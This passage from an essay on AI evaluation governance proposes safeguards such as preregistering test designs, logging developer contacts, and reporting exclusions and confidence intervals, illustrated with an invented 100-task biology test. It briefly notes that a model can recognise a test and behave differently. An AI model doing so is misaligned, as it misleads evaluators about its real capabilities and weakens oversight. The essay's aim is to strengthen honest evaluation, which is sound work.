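Consultation takes weeks and could reveal the test. An evaluator could limit both problems by consulting once on a method it plans to use for several models, and by publishing the types of task but not the tasks.

### Who decides, and on equal terms

The IMF's *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (2025) says the law should let statistical offices use their professional judgment to choose methods and publish findings. A contract could give an AI evaluator a weaker version of this protection. A named person at the evaluator would sign the design and the report, and the developer could object publicly but not delay either. This would prevent the developer from getting its way by prolonging the comment process. The evaluator would sometimes keep a mistake despite objections,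 so the developer needs the right to publish a reply.

Having the final say over its conclusions protects an evaluator much less if someone else chose the question. *How independent is the OBR, and why does it matter?* (Walsh, 2021) argues that the Office for Budget Responsibility is less independent than most people think, partly because the Treasury prescribes its mandate. The investigators at OpenAI had a similar problem, since they controlled their analysis but could not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour. An evaluator should therefore have the final say over the question too, or at least tell readers who chose it.

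Equal treatment is easier to arrange. The Dutch forecaster uses the same method to estimate the cost of every participating party's plans, and an AI evaluator could give all developers the same notice, chance to comment and number of trial runs. This would prevent a company from privately testing more versions than its rivals.

However, identical test conditions are not always fair. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online essay, says that every model should ideally be tested under the same conditions, but acknowledges that developers train models to work well with particular tools. An evaluator could test each model twice, once with a common set-up and once with a set-up the developer recommends, and publish both scores. This would roughly double the computing cost. The evaluator would also need to limit the number of recommended set-ups, so that no company can pick the luckiest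 of many results.

### Who sees the results early

Britain's Office for National Statistics ended ministers' routine early access to its figures without obvious harm. But AI developers have a better reason to see an evaluation report early, because they may need to correct facts or protect secrets. An evaluator could show a draft to a published list of people for a fixed period and accept comments only on factual errors and secrets.

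The evaluator should keep scores produced during the test private until it has decided which tasks to exclude, so that a high score cannot prompt the developer to look for flaws. With a closed model, this also requires the developer not to store or read the test traffic, since it could work out the scores from it.

The evaluator has to break secrecy about scores when a finding is urgent. If it discovers that anyone can easily get dangerous instructions from a model already in use, it should tell the developer at once and record that it did. The developer would then learn something about the result early, but waiting would leave people exposed to a known danger.

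### Registering the design before seeing the results

Budget watchdogs and statisticians publish their methods, but preregistration is stricter. UK AISI borrows this practice from science when it approves its evaluations in advance. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the full procedure. Before an experiment, researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public website that records the time. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures from it.

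Psychologists turned to registration after many of their published findings could not be replicated. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project in which 97 per cent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repeat studies did. Registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more negative results, as one would expect if registration reduces selective reporting. However, researchers who register their work may also differ in other ways.

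Vaccaro studies experiments on how AI agents behave, which involve many of the same choices as safety tests. To show how much those choices matter, she simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring. She varied choices such as the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring.

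Some economists see little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need registration more, because a researcher can easily try many versions and publish only one. She is right, and an evaluator has even more reason to register its tests, since a developer may also be urging it to use a particular version.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that evaluators can register a design before a model exists. The researchers first tested 14 existing models with 11 configurations. On 25 March 2026, they registered those configurations, the rules for excluding answers and the criteria for which future models would qualify. They later tested the six qualifying models released since then, so nobody could have chosen the rules to suit those models' results. An AI evaluator that tests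 each new generation of models could work the same way, and would have less left to negotiate when a developer offered it four days for an evaluation.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks whether evaluators publicly registered their design, including their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks, before building the test. A dishonest evaluator could still run the test first and register afterwards. This is easier to detect with an unreleased model, because the developer knows when it first gave the evaluator access. For other models, Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which reveals trial and error only if they report it honestly.

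Registration could also cause more stress and longer projects, according to research cited in *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance. The scientists in that research still recommended registration overall.

Plans sometimes have to change, and an evaluator that sticks to a broken plan will publish a bad result. It can anticipate some problems with conditional rules. Vaccaro gives the example of switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90 per cent. For surprises, the evaluator should leave the registered design untouched and add a dated amendment with:

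- the change and the reason for it
- the person or company that proposed it
- the results the evaluator had seen by then
- the score with and without the change, where it can calculate both

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, follows part of this practice by listing its departures from its registered plan in a separate section. Listing the results already seen matters most when a developer proposed the change, because a request to remove a task deserves more suspicion if it came after the developer learned that the model had solved it.

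### A sequence for talking to developers early

These safeguards can be combined into a sequence built around the recorded test plan that Kalkar and colleagues propose. They would give the full record to the company and an oversight body, and a structured statement to the public. The sequence below would make more of the discussion public.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What the developer does | What the evaluator keeps |
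|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Writes the question, types of task, settings, scoring, exclusion rule and threshold, and lists the facts it lacks | Nothing yet | The dated first version |
| Comment | Shares practice tasks but not the real ones | Supplies facts in one document and opinions in another, by a deadline | Answers, refusals and comments |
| Reply | Accepts or rejects each comment, with a reason | May state a final objection | The replies |
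| Fix | A named person signs and registers the design | Has no further say in it | The dated second version |
| Test | Runs the test and records any changes | Provides technical help but sees no scores | Amendments and a log of the help |
| Report | Publishes the results with both versions, minus sensitive details | Checks the draft for factual errors and secrets | Requested edits and replies |

The evaluator drafts the test before hearing from the developer so that it doesn't start from the developer's view of the risk. It asks the developer for facts and opinions separately because it needs only the facts. Keeping the drafts from before and after the developer's comments lets readers see how those comments changed the test. If the first draft included fine-tuning and the second did not, readers can look up who objected and why the evaluator agreed.

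The sequence will not fit into four days, so an evaluator would have to finish most of it before receiving the model, then use its time with the model for testing.

### The 100-task test, done this way

In the invented biology test described earlier, the developer recommended better settings and then got 20 tasks removed, which took its model from above the 55 per cent threshold to below it. Under the new sequence, the developer recommends its settings in writing before the test. The evaluator registers a plan to run the test with both the default and the recommended settings and report both sets of results.

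It also registers a rule for excluding tasks. Two outside biologists will check all 100 tasks without knowing which ones the model solved. They will remove a task only if both find a fault from a fixed list, such as a question that reveals its answer or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. Scores obtained with the recommended settings, after exclusions, will be compared with the threshold.

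Suppose the biologists remove the same 20 tasks, 18 of which the model had solved. The report would give 42 out of 100 with default settings, 58 out of 100 with recommended settings, and 40 out of 80 after exclusions. A reader can see that the exclusions moved the result across the threshold and that the rule for them was set beforehand. The split of 18 to 2 also looks less suspicious than before, because the reviewers checked every task without knowing the results and so could not have singled out the ones the model solved. The faults probably made those tasks easier.

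If the developer had instead raised its 20 objections after seeing the score, the evaluator could still have considered them, but would have had to report 58 out of 100 as the main result and the removal as an amendment.

Publishing the counts also lets readers see how uncertain the scores are. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. The same kind of calculation gives about 48 to 67 per cent for 58 out of 100, and 39 to 61 per cent for 40 out of 80. Both intervals include the 55 per cent threshold, so neither score clearly shows whether the model is above or below it. Narrowing the margin to three percentage points either way would take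 about 1,000 tasks. An evaluator that can't write that many should decide in advance how to treat an unclear result, for example by assuming that the model has crossed the threshold.

Readers still have to trust the biologists about the faults, because the tasks are secret. They also can't tell whether the developer supplied the model it will release, or whether the evaluator left an awkward topic out of its first draft to avoid an argument. Neither the log nor a comparison of the two versions would reveal that omission.

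### Where the comparison with governments fails

Safeguards that depend on the evaluator's own conduct carry over to AI evaluation much better than the right to information does, because most AI evaluators lack the legal protection that budget watchdogs and statistical offices have. HM Treasury said in its review of the OBR that the watchdog needed security in legislation and budget. According to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce survive on whatever access they can negotiate. An invited evaluator can keep a contact log, register its designs and publish refusals, but it cannot make a developer accept these terms.

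Developers can also change evaluators, whereas a British Chancellor cannot replace the OBR with a more agreeable forecaster. An evaluator that published every refusal might lose work to one that published none. The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would prevent this, because a company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would submit their plans as bids, and acceptance of their work would depend partly on whether they had followed those plans. Without such a fund, evaluators would have to adopt the same rules together. One advantage of competition is that rival developers have a reason to complain if an evaluator favours one of them.

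Openness about methods can make an AI test less accurate, because a developer can train a model on the test. Governments also design policies to score well on official statistics, but an economy can't be trained on the questions in an employment survey. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that every test loses value as developers and models adapt to it. Its claim that models adapt during an evaluation without human involvement is too strong. A model can recognise a test and behave differently, but evaluators don't normally retrain it during the evaluation. The general point is still sound, and OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had accidentally included parts of several standard tests in GPT-4's training data.

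An evaluator can register a secret design by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. It could later show the file to a trusted body to confirm that the design had not changed. Issues in Science and Technology also recommends setting expiry dates for tests and using several evaluators with different incentives. Replacing tests makes it harder to compare models over time. Evaluators could borrow a method from statisticians and run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, to see how much of a change in scores comes from the new test.

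Some AI evaluation findings are too dangerous to publish in full, which is rarely true of inflation figures. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. For example, the public could learn how an evaluator built and checked a biology test, perhaps with made-up sample questions, while a government institute saw the real questions. Jackson and colleagues also found support for several levels of disclosure at their workshop. This makes the public record less complete than a statistical office's, so someone other than the developer must be able to check the withheld part.

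### Would a log drive conversations out of sight?

A plausible objection to logging contacts is that staff who know a log will show what they say may say it over lunch instead. Direct evidence on how often this happens would be valuable. A log that everyone avoids could be worse than none, because readers would take a short list of contacts as proof that there had been little contact.

Under the sequence above, an evaluator may change a registered design only if it publishes who proposed the change and why. A developer that wants an exclusion therefore has to request it in writing, even if it first raised the idea informally. The evaluator's staff could also be required to record any informal design advice within a day of receiving it, including advice they reject. They would have some reason to comply, since an unexplained change would look worse than an explained one.

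This safeguard is weaker before the first draft, when a casual remark can shape the design without leaving any change to explain. It is also weaker for evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff, because they could not record every conversation. They could still log advice about the design, and colleagues who had not been in the office could write the first draft.
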